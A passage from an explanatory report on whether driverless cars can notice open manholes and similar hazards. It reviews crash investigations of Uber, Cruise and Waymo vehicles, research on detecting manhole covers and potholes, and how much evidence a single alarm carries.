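Here R is the number of reported crashes at open manholes, N is the number of open manholes in the cars' paths, m is the share that the cars miss, and c is the share of misses that cause reportable damage. The number of reports alone does not determine the miss rate. If there are two reports and half of all misses cause reportable damage, the fleet missed half of the open manholes if it met eight, but only one in a thousand if it met 4,000.

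Having no crash reports doesn't establish how risky open manholes are for driverless cars either. The table gives the highest crash risk per manhole that is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an assumed record of 270 million fleet miles without a reported crash at an open manhole.

| Open manholes in the cars' paths | Number met | Highest compatible crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| One per million miles | 270 | 1.1% |
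| One per 10 million miles | 27 | 10.5% |
| One per 90 million miles | 3 | 63% |

If only half of the misses do damage, the limits on the miss rate double, and the last row provides no limit. The calculation also treats the 270 million miles as a test of one system, although Waymo changed its software and maps many times over that distance.

A company could try to use its own recordings to count the open manholes its cars encounter. Cruise, a former robotaxi company, made internal estimates for pits, which the next section covers. But if the car's software does the counting, it leaves out any holes it missed, unless they damaged the car. If a fleet detected one hole and missed nine without damage, it would count one hole and no misses. Matching city records of missing covers against the cars' routes would give a count that doesn't depend on the cars' detectors. Human reviewers could then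 check the sensor data from each passage to see whether the car registered the hole, steered round it or straddled it by chance.

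## Individual cases: people in the road, pits and wet concrete

After a few collisions, investigators have obtained the car's recordings, which show moment by moment what the software registered and how it responded.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from data that Uber supplied. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign blame.

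The road was dry and had street lights. The car carried a roof lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor faults. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, judging by the recorded speeds. From there it could have stopped by braking at about 2 metres per second squared, about as hard as a driver brakes for a red light.

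Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted an object's path from the usual goal of that category and the object's earlier positions. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

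| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
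| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software gave the woman a new label, it had only one position for her and couldn't calculate her movement. When a label lasted a little longer, the software relied on the goal it assumed she had and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car. But she was walking across the road from left to right.

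The static prediction at 1.5 seconds was particularly harmful because the software planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later that path was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

By then the car was about 22 metres away. When the label first changed to bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. At that speed it needed about 39 metres to stop, allowing half a second to react. The sensors had therefore provided data early enough for the car to stop, but the system mislabelled her and lost track of her movement each time the label changed.

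A correct label in a single frame probably wouldn't have been enough. The software gave pedestrians no goal outside a crosswalk, because its designers hadn't accounted for jaywalking. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian.

### How Uber's software held back the brakes

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The second limit, on what engineers call jerk, prevents sudden jolts. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this delay, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.

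After the second had passed, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent a collision. If braking couldn't prevent it, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

In Tempe, the one-second wait ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the woman. The car had slowed from about 44 to 39 mph in the last few seconds, mainly because its route turned right at the next junction.

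Removing the wait would not have helped much by itself. If a car's deceleration can increase by only 5 metres per second cubed, the car loses about 8 mph in 1.2 seconds. Uber raised that limit to 20 after the crash, which would allow a loss of about 16 mph in the same time. Police estimated that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 of the remaining 22 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Brakes take a moment to do that, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

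Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the wait because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. This is the trade-off between false alarms and misses described earlier, and Uber was relying on its operator to catch the misses. The operator looked down towards her phone about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before, so she was looking down for nearly the whole sequence in the table.

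The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, the company's weak supervision of operators, and the woman's decision to cross away from a crosswalk. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or reduce the force of the impact. Even with a distracted operator, a better tracker might have prevented the death.

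Volvo had equipped the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in the woman's movement. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

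Uber changed its software so that relabelling an object no longer erased its earlier positions. It also added crossing away from a crosswalk to the possible goals for pedestrians and removed the one-second wait in stages. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 mph. In its own simulation, software from September 2018 labelled the woman a pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked in time. The simulation is a useful check on the repair, but developers who know exactly what went wrong should be able to pass a test based on it.

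Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. By the rule of thumb used earlier for leaf piles, 50,000 trips without such a collision show only that the risk is below about 1 in 17,000 per trip. The records of one collision revealed a fault that could affect any object whose label kept changing. A single case can therefore prove that a fault exists and explain how it leads to a crash, but we can't use it to work out how often labels changed across Uber's fleet or whether robotaxis in 2026 have a similar fault.

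### San Francisco, 2023: moving off after the impact

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco made its most serious errors after a collision, whereas the software in Tempe had misinterpreted a person before the collision there. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise at the time.

At 9:29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit a woman at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then moved off with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

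Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent concluded the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent also found that the car couldn't have predicted the accident. The car slowed slightly just before it hit her. If this is right, perception worked until the first impact, and the car had little chance of avoiding it.

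The woman then fell so low that only her legs remained in view of the lidar detector, and the software failed to locate her. It also classified the frontal impact as a side collision. It misjudged the car's position and didn't register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

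The car therefore pulled over to the kerb, as its designers intended it to do after a side collision. This is sensible after a scrape with another car because it clears the lane, but it is extremely dangerous when a person may be under the car. The designers could have required the car to stay put whenever someone had been directly in front of it just before an impact.

Luu, who published detailed notes on the official review, writes that the software could have moved the car as far as 100 feet in this manoeuvre. The car stopped after 20 feet because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software misclassified as a broken wheel-speed sensor. The speeds differed because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg.

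Better lidar coverage near the ground would have helped, and so would retaining a person's last known position for longer. The tracker had followed the woman until moments before she disappeared from view, and the car needed to treat her as probably still there. The same applies to children who were playing beside a leaf pile a minute before the car stopped detecting them.

The evidence has some limits. Cruise commissioned both Exponent's analysis and the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of the company's dealings with regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report barely covers Cruise's dealings with GM. Koopman (2024) notes that the public version of Exponent's report has redactions. But Quinn Emanuel did criticize Cruise, blaming "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude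 towards regulators, among other things.

The case also shows that a company's first crash report can be misleading. By the morning after the collision, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to Luu's notes. Cruise's report to NHTSA that afternoon left this out, and so did its update eight days later. The paralegal who filed the update didn't add the dragging because nobody had told them to. Cruise included it only in its 30-day report, on 2 November. Anyone who read only the first two reports would probably have concluded that a human driver had caused the whole accident.

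California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of what the company had failed to disclose. Cruise then recalled 950 of its systems. NHTSA had also begun to investigate whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians in the road, and it pursued the question in *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023). The San Francisco collision was one of four events behind that inquiry. The inquiry was about how the cars usually behaved, which couldn't be determined from Exponent's explanation of one crash.

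### Santa Monica, 2026: a child between stopped cars

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car.

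The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was heading north on 24th Street at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side facing away from the Waymo car. She walked round the front of her vehicle and crossed quickly between it and a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight.

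Earlier accounts, including NHTSA's summary when it opened its investigation, placed her behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB instead described a queue of school traffic, which may make the danger easier to foresee because parents often let children out while they wait. Police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

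Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, which could matter a great deal to a child.

If the car and the human both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the whole difference comes from the car starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier. That is believable for a system that doesn't need to move a foot to the brake pedal. But it is Waymo's own calculation, and the public summary doesn't give the human response time used.

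The comparison also assumes that the human was travelling at 17 mph. A careful driver passing a line of cars outside a school might have gone more slowly, and even slightly less speed would have made a large difference. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over each metre. For the Waymo car it fell from 17² = 289 to 6² = 36, a drop of 253. A car travelling at 15 mph starts with only 225, so if it had braked just as hard from the same place, it would have stopped before reaching her, whatever that rate of braking was.

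Fifteen mph was also the speed limit in the school zone the car had left about 40 feet earlier, but the limit at the crash site was 25 mph. A car driving at 25 mph and braking from the same place would have hit her at about 19 mph, so the Waymo car's lower speed had already helped considerably. Both calculations leave out the fact that a car going at a different speed would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

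Where the car hit her also matters. She was crossing from the car's left and had reached its right headlight, so she had nearly cleared its path. To use invented figures, if she was running at 3 metres per second and had half a metre left to go, she needed less than 0.2 seconds more. As in Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, a car can sometimes avoid hitting someone by arriving slightly later, without stopping.

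If Waymo's account is accurate, the stopped vehicles hid the girl and the car responded quickly once part of her was visible, so late labelling was not the main problem. The remaining question is whether the software should have planned for a child coming out of that queue and slowed down beforehand. Waymo's comparison can't answer this because it begins when the child appears.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January that covers an estimated 3,067 cars. The agency will examine whether the car that struck the child took appropriate care near a school at drop-off time, how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. It has also asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of the company's reply.

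The NTSB has not published a probable cause. Its account of 3 March 2026 is preliminary, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing.

The aftermath was very different from the one in San Francisco. The Waymo car stopped almost immediately, in its lane. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had walked to the pavement by herself, so this wasn't the hardest case, in which someone is still under the car.

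### Cruise's internal documents

On 6 November 2023, five weeks after the San Francisco collision, The Intercept published an article by Sam Biddle based on internal Cruise material about children and large holes in the road.

Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* reports that one safety assessment said Cruise cars "may not exercise additional care around children". The documents attributed this partly to the lack of a precise classifier for small road users. They also said Cruise had little data to estimate the risk because its cars had encountered so few children.

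Cruise replied that its cars did detect children but didn't classify them as children. In this report's terms, detection worked, but classification stopped at "pedestrian". The distinction matters because a car can brake for a pedestrian without knowing the person's age. But the defence is incomplete, because a child beside the road is more likely than an adult to run out suddenly, and a prediction module that receives only the label "pedestrian" can't allow for that.

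The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* reports that in one test, a Cruise car detected a dummy the size of a small child and still hit it at 28 mph. Under the same assumptions as for the track tests, a car at that speed needs about 17 metres to stop. If the dummy came into view 10 metres away, even an instant and correct label might not have prevented the collision. If it was in view from 50 metres, the planner failed badly. The published accounts don't give the distance, so it is unclear which happened.

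TheStreet's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* cites another assessment, based on simulation, according to which Cruise couldn't rule out that a fully autonomous car "might have struck the child". A Cruise spokesperson told TheStreet that the article misrepresented the company's practices. Cruise did acknowledge to The Intercept that, in simulation, its cars had sometimes briefly lost track of children at the side of the road. It said it had fixed the problem and had never encountered it on public streets.

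Cruise also ran fewer driverless cars during the day so that they would encounter fewer children. This was a sensible limit on the operating domain, and Cruise judged it effective, but it must also have slowed collection of the data Cruise said it lacked.

According to The Intercept, Cruise estimated that one of its cars would drive into an empty pit about once a year, and into a pit with people in it about once every four years. These figures are the closest thing to a published estimate of how often a fleet misses pits and other negative obstacles. The Intercept also reviewed video of a Cruise car driving right up to a construction pit with workers inside, which SFist's *Cruise Recalling Self-Driving Robotaxis Nationwide Amidst Report Vehicles Had Safety Issues* (2023) describes as nearly driving into the hole.

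If such events are independent and happen once every four years on average, the chance of at least one in any given year is 22 per cent. For empty pits, at one a year, it is 63 per cent. If the estimates were for about 950 cars, the number of systems in Cruise's recall, an average car would drive into an empty pit once in 950 years, and an engineer who rode in one car for a whole career would almost certainly never see it happen.

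The risk to the public depends on the size of the fleet. With ten times as many cars on similar streets, the same estimates would mean ten empty pits a year and five occupied ones every two years. A rate that seemed tolerable during a small trial could become unacceptable as the company grew, even if the software got no worse.

As with crash reports, these figures don't give a miss rate without a count of the pits the cars encountered. The published accounts don't explain how Cruise arrived at the figures, so the figures are better evidence that the company recognised the weakness than of its exact size. They may also be weak evidence about manholes, because a construction pit is usually much larger.

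### Wet concrete and a pit in Chongqing

In August 2023, a driverless Cruise car drove into wet concrete in San Francisco and got stuck. The concrete was neither a positive nor a negative obstacle, because fresh concrete has much the same shape as finished road once workers have levelled it. Lidar therefore measures a flat surface where the prior map has a street, and a safety layer that brakes for anything solid would not brake for it.

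Wet concrete might appear to a camera as a smooth, shiny patch with a sharp edge, but so can a wet street. As with the leaf pile, the sensors detect the surface but not whether it will bear the car's weight. The best clues are usually the cones, workers, machinery and unfinished edge around the concrete. If the site was clearly closed off, the car had ordinary positive obstacles to detect, and either perception missed them or the planner misjudged the gap between them. If it wasn't, site protection failed as well, and a human driver might have made the same mistake.

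In August 2025, a car from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, fell into a pit in Chongqing. Accounts conflict over whether there were barriers around the pit, which makes it hard to judge the car's performance. No official finding on the cause appears to be public.

If the pit was 3 metres long (an invented figure), it would fill about 0.6 degrees of a roof sensor's view from 22 metres away, between four and five times as much as a manhole. About 26 cm of its far wall would be visible, compared with 5 cm for a manhole. Even a lidar with beams 0.4 degrees apart would always put at least one beam into it. Most of the geometric reasons for missing a manhole therefore apply less strongly to the pit, although one beam of odd points could still look like noise.

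A solid barrier 1 metre high at the edge would span about 2.6 degrees vertically, enough for six beams. It would also stand above the road, and construction barriers are common enough for any developer to have trained on them. If the car drove through one, the accident had little to do with holes, because the car either missed an obstacle it should have detected or detected it and chose a bad path. If there was no barrier, the car had to recognise the pit from missing or distant laser returns, and the site's operator had left out protection that human drivers also depend on.

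It is also possible that a barrier had fallen over or stood on only one side. Both the site and the car may then have failed, and neither failure would excuse the other. Photographs taken after the accident might not settle this, because the car or its rescuers could have moved the barriers. The car's recordings from the last few seconds before the accident would be much better evidence.

These two accidents show that driverless cars on public streets have failed to avoid surfaces that couldn't support them. Without those recordings, we can't tell which part of the software was at fault. The accidents also don't show whether driverless cars do this more often than human drivers, who drive into wet concrete and construction pits too but usually don't make international news when they do.

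### No documented case of an open manhole

There appears to be no documented case of a driverless or driver-assisted car driving into an open manhole while the system was in control. The closest case is the Zoox test car described earlier, which hit a loose cover after its human operator took over. There is therefore no public evidence from real traffic of what a driverless car would do at an open manhole, a question Piękniewski raised in 2017.

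This may be good news, but crash reports omit cars that straddle a hole unharmed and don't always identify the hazard clearly. In a driver-assisted car, the driver may steer away before anyone can tell whether the system would have reacted. News reports may also mention the hole but leave out whether any automation was on.

A single case with complete recordings would still be useful. As in Tempe, investigators could check whether a laser beam entered the opening, whether the software marked the area as drivable, and whether the planned path put a wheel across it. They could then tell whether the sensor was too coarse or the software discarded a usable warning.

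## Experiments and trials on noticing a missing manhole cover

No driverless car has been recorded encountering an open manhole, so experiments are the only way to find out whether one would notice it. A detector picks up only what is present, so to notice a missing cover the car needs either direct evidence of a hole or a reason to expect a cover at that spot.

Thieves take manhole covers to sell the metal, floodwater pushes them up from below, and road crews lift them off to work underneath. It is hard to establish how often this happens. Potholes are better documented, and *BS Dataset* (Benedetti and Bortolotto, 2026) cites about 207,000 pothole-related vehicle repairs in Sweden in 2014. There seem to be no comparable national totals for missing covers or the injuries they cause.

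For *Data-Augmented Deep Learning Models for Abnormal Road Manhole Cover Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) drove an engineering vehicle with a fixed camera that took one photo a second. They labelled 5,105 manholes in a collection of 22,872 photos. Of these manholes, 4,781 had normal covers, 202 had raised or sunken ones, 81 had damaged ones and 41 had none. About one cover in 125 was therefore missing, which is hard to believe as a rate for a whole city. Beijing has about 3.6 million utility covers, according to *Application of Improved YOLOv8 Image Model in Urban Manhole Cover Defect Management* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2025), and at that rate nearly 29,000 would be missing. The vehicle may have photographed some holes more than once, or driven on unusually neglected roads.

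### Image detectors for open, broken and closed covers

Forty-one missing covers are far too few to train a detector, especially as Zhang and colleagues kept 40 per cent of the abnormal covers for testing. So they took close-up phone photos of another 82 abnormal covers, 20 of them missing, and pasted these into the road photos. Their software fits an ellipse to the rim, stretches it into a circle and tilts the circle to match the view from the vehicle. One network finds the road surface so that the cover doesn't land on a tree or a wall, and another blends the colours. This produced 809 examples of missing covers.

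The table shows how pasting affected average precision, counting a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Detector | No pasting | Random pasting | Pasting with matched perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastestDet | 63.2% | 67.4% | 76.1% |
| YOLOv5s | 61.9% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| CenterNet | 64.1% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| RetinaNet | 50.5% | 70.3% | 70.7% |
| YOLOv7 | 73.4% | 80.5% | 81.8% |

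Most of the gain came from having more examples, and the careful perspective added little for most detectors. The scores are averages over the different kinds of cover, so the result for missing covers alone could be better or worse. The test set contained only about 16 missing covers, so failing to detect one more would lower the share found by about six percentage points.

The detector's range is a bigger limitation. Zhang and colleagues pasted covers only into a band in the lower third of the image, because the different kinds of cover look too similar farther away for a network to distinguish. They tilted the pasted covers by 55 to 80 degrees. If the camera was 2 metres above the road and the angle is measured from straight down, 80 degrees corresponds to about 11 metres ahead, half the stopping distance from 30 mph. The estimate is rough because nobody had calibrated the camera.

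Ding and colleagues report a much higher figure, 98.6 per cent accuracy, for a model that sorts covers into good, broken, shifted and lost. Their photos come from five years of manual inspections in central Beijing. They cropped each photo around the cover and resized it to 512 by 512 pixels, so the model never had to find a cover that appears as a small, flattened ellipse in a street scene. The model takes 9.8 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 centimetres, so it is fast enough to use in a car. The obstacle is image quality, because an inspector standing beside a manhole gets a far better picture than a car 22 metres away.

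The 98.6 per cent figure also calls for caution, because it is unclear how many of the test images were new to the model. Ding and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of the images for testing, which would be about 3,840 of the 19,208 they had after adding altered copies, but the correct answers they list for the four classes add up to 7,117. The model most often confused broken and lost covers, in about 3.5 per cent of cases. A city would send a repair crew to either, but the difference matters for a car, which can often drive over a cracked cover but not over an open shaft.

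Several other datasets include manholes but don't record whether they are open. *M2S-RoAD* (2025), which pairs camera images with lidar data from rural roads, defines a manhole as a covered opening. *YOLOv8-Based Visual Detection of Road Hazards* (2023) uses 3,770 images with labels for potholes, manholes and sewer covers, partly to keep the model from mistaking a cover for a pothole. A detector trained on such labels may report "manhole" with high confidence without indicating whether the cover is there.

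Simply finding a cover is easier. *Real-time detection of road manhole covers with a deep learning model* reports a mean average precision of 96.6 per cent for a specialised detector on a manhole-cover dataset, but two general-purpose detectors reached 96.1 per cent on the same data. The examples of missed objects in *Storm-Drain and Manhole Detection Using the RetinaNet Method* are in shadow, small or cut off by the edge of the image.

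### Pothole detectors tested from moving cars

Potholes are far more common than open manholes, so researchers can collect enough examples to test how well a detector works on roads it wasn't trained on. Benedetti and Bortolotto fixed a smartphone to the windscreen of a Volkswagen Golf and collected 17,553 images containing more than 24,704 potholes in three Italian regions. They trained six detectors on three public pothole datasets, then tested the detectors on the new images.

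The mean average precision of RT-DETR, one of the strongest detectors, fell from 69 per cent on test images from the public datasets to 35 per cent on the Italian ones. Adding Italian images to the training data raised the Italian figure to 62 per cent. Benedetti and Bortolotto attribute the drop partly to motion blur and video compression, and add that traffic, vegetation and shadows cause false alarms. A detector for open manholes would face the same problems with far fewer training examples.

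Even the 62 per cent applies only to potholes that looked large enough to label, which meant a box of at least about 150 by 70 pixels in frames of 3,840 by 2,160. If each row of pixels covers 0.02 degrees and the phone is 1.3 metres above the road, a hole 0.6 metres long fills 70 rows only when it is about 5 metres away. A car travelling at 30 mph covers that distance in less than half a second.

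Lidar tests give a similar picture. Ming, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *LOGOS*, describe a method that models the road as many overlapping flat patches:

1. The software moves a 4-metre-square window across the road in 2-metre steps and fits a patch to the lidar points in each window.
2. It discards patches that don't continue smoothly from their neighbours, because these probably contain an obstacle.
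3. For every lidar point, it calculates the height above or below the nearby patches, giving closer patches more weight.
4. On city streets, it marks a point as a negative obstacle if it lies more than 5 centimetres below the modelled surface.

As calculated earlier, about 5 centimetres of a manhole's far wall is visible to a roof sensor at the stopping distance from 30 mph. Only a beam that hits the very lowest part of that strip would pass the depth threshold. At 15 metres, about a third of the visible wall is deep enough.

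Ming and colleagues tested the method on 1,270 frames from city streets and a mine. People had labelled every point in these frames as road, positive obstacle or negative obstacle. The table gives results for small obstacles in the middle of the road. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | F1, positive obstacles | F1, negative obstacles |
|---|---|---|
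| One flat plane | 0.200 | 0.048 |
| One curved surface | 0.301 | 0.094 |
| TA-TOS, a grid of heights | 0.593 | 0.302 |
| LOGOS | 0.676 | 0.345 |

If misses and false alarms were equally common, a score of 0.345 would mean that the software found about a third of the points in potholes and cracks, and that about a third of the points it flagged were correct. Its accuracy was still 99.7 per cent, because nearly every point in the middle of a road is road. A program that labelled every point as road would probably be about as accurate.

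The overall scores are also misleading for holes. Ming and colleagues thinned the city data from about 115 lidar points per square metre to 0.64, and the overall F1 score fell only from 0.960 to 0.903. A 0.6-metre manhole would contain about 32 points at the original density and 0.2 at the lowest, so most open manholes in the thinned data would contain no points. The score probably stays high because kerbs and pavements account for most of the obstacle points. In these data, manhole covers are also classed as positive obstacles, along with kerbs, so if a cover went missing, its location would have to be reclassified as a negative obstacle.

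The method takes 57 milliseconds per frame on a laptop processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.8 metres in that time. Like the image detectors, it is fast enough to run in a moving car but is poor at finding small holes.

### Expecting a cover to be there

*Open Stamped Parts Dataset* (2024) addresses the reverse problem in factory inspection, which is finding where a press failed to make a hole in a metal part. A missing hole looks like featureless smooth metal, so the software detects the holes that are present and infers which ones are missing. The recording session captured no missing holes, so the developers erased some holes from the images to create a test set. A road version would look for manhole covers at known positions and treat a failure to find one as a warning.

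Sometimes the surrounding scene shows that a cover should be there. *HighwayVerse* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions about highway faults, includes a drone photo of a row of covers over a roadside ditch with one missing. The possible faults described in the questions include a raised slab, a cracked slab and a dark rectangular break in line with the slotted covers. The row makes the gap obvious from above. Manholes are usually too far apart to form a row in a car's view, so the car needs a prior map, or context such as traffic cones, to infer that a cover should be there.

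Survey vehicles can make such a map. *Customized Mobile LiDAR System for Manhole Cover Detection and Identification* describes one that finds the outline of each cover from the brightness of the laser returns. It then compares the heights of the cover, its rim and the surrounding road to determine whether the cover needs repair. Most covers were 60 or 80 centimetres across. Zhang and colleagues object that such equipment is expensive and the processing slow, but a city would need to find each manhole only once and then record changes.

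With the map in place, a car could check each cover as follows:

1. **Find its own position.** The car matches its sensor readings to the map. An error of half a degree in its heading moves the expected position of a manhole 22 metres ahead by about 19 centimetres.
2. **Work out where the cover should appear.** At 22 metres, a 0.6-metre cover should fill about 78 by 6 pixels in a camera with 0.02-degree pixels. If the car's nose dips by a tenth of a degree, the expected position is wrong by five rows, almost the height of the cover. The software therefore has to line up the picture with nearby lane markings or kerbs first.
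3. **Check that the place is in view.** If another car or a heap of leaves hides it, the result is "unknown", which is different from "missing".
4. **Compare.** The software looks for the texture of a cover, for laser returns at road height and for signs of a hole. It also has to allow for a third possibility, that a road crew has paved over the cover or put a steel plate on it.
5. **Combine the results and act.** The car adds up the evidence from successive frames, adjusts its path and reports the difference to whoever maintains the map.

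Experiments on map changes have tested the first and last steps more than the ones in between. *RTMap* (2025) combines positioning, mapping and change detection in one system, and cars that drive the same road repeatedly contribute to a shared map. Its examples of change are altered lanes and construction zones. *CleanMAP* (2025) also merges maps from many drives, using a confidence score to choose the best recordings, and demonstrates the result on shifted and newly added lanes. A car gets many chances to detect that a lane has moved, because a lane is several metres wide and hundreds of metres long, whereas a manhole appears as a few rows of pixels for a second or two.

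*SceneEdited* (2025) comes closer to what noticing a missing cover requires. It pairs outdated three-dimensional maps of a city with current ones, along with up-to-date images and lidar scans. An open manhole changes the shape of the road surface. Most earlier work, however, updated the map layer that stores lanes and signs, and *SceneEdited* notes that there is very little support for updating the layer that stores surface shape. The paper also warns that changes found in images may lack precise geometry or be misaligned with the map, which would matter a great deal for an opening 60 centimetres across.

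A fixed sensor avoids the positioning problem. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) reviews systems in which a lidar beside a railway crossing records the empty crossing, then flags anything that differs from the recording. The same method could detect open manholes at a busy junction. Seen from the top of a 6-metre pole 10 metres away, an open manhole fills about 1.5 degrees of the view, about 11 times as much as from a car 22 metres away. However, one method in the review first extracts only the points above the road surface, which makes sense for finding a stalled car on the tracks but would remove a hole from the data before the comparison.

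### How much one alarm is worth

Suppose 1 cover in 100,000 is missing, and a check catches 95 per cent of missing covers while raising a false alarm at 0.1 per cent of the covers that are in place. These are invented figures, and the false-alarm rate is probably optimistic. In a city with 3.6 million covers, 36 would be missing and the check would catch about 34 of them. It would also raise about 3,600 false alarms. The chance that a cover is gone after one alarm is therefore

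34 / (34 + 3,600) ≈ 0.9 per cent

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if missing / chance of an alarm if present)

Before an alarm, the odds that a cover is missing are about 1 to 100,000. An alarm multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, giving odds of 0.0095 to 1, or a probability of 0.9 per cent. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds by 950 again, giving about 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. But requiring both alarms catches only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of missing covers. If the car passes 200 covers an hour, one check causes a false alarm every five hours, and two independent checks cause one every 5,000 hours.

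How common missing covers are matters as much as a second alarm. If 1 cover in 125 were missing, as in the photos that Zhang and colleagues collected, a single alarm would mean an 88 per cent chance of an open hole. A car should therefore give more weight to a single alarm after a flood or in a district where covers have been stolen.

By the same calculation, failing to find a cover is weak evidence on its own that it is missing. Suppose a detector finds 97 per cent of the covers that are there and never reports a cover that isn't there. A failure to find a cover then multiplies the odds that it is missing by 1 / 0.03, or about 33, instead of 950. The chance that the cover is missing rises only to about 1 in 3,000, because detectors overlook covers far more often than covers disappear. The evidence would be stronger if the map also stored how reliably cars had detected that particular cover.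 If they had found it on 999 of the last 1,000 passes in similar light, one failure would multiply the odds by about 1,000.

### Why looking again with the same sensor adds little

A car's camera photographs a manhole dozens of times as the car approaches. If two of those frames trigger an alarm for a missing cover, the second alarm counts as full additional evidence only if the likely causes of a false alarm differ between the frames. A wet, dark cover that looks like an open shaft in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

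Suppose half of the 3,600 false alarms come from lasting causes such as water, shadow or a worn surface, and the other half from random noise. A second look removes nearly all the random ones but leaves the other 1,800. The chance that the cover is missing then rises from 0.9 per cent to about 2 per cent, not 90 per cent, and ten more looks would hardly change it.

Looking from different distances works somewhat better, because about twice as much of a manhole's far wall is visible from 11 metres as from 22. But a car at 30 mph can't stop within 11 metres, though it may still be able to steer a little.

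Different types of sensor can still share some weaknesses. A wet manhole cover, for example, can mislead both the camera and the lidar. A thermal camera at night, or a report from outside the car, would be a more independent check. Another car from the same fleet would not add that independence if it runs the same software and arrives while the cover is still wet.

### Acting on a doubtful alarm

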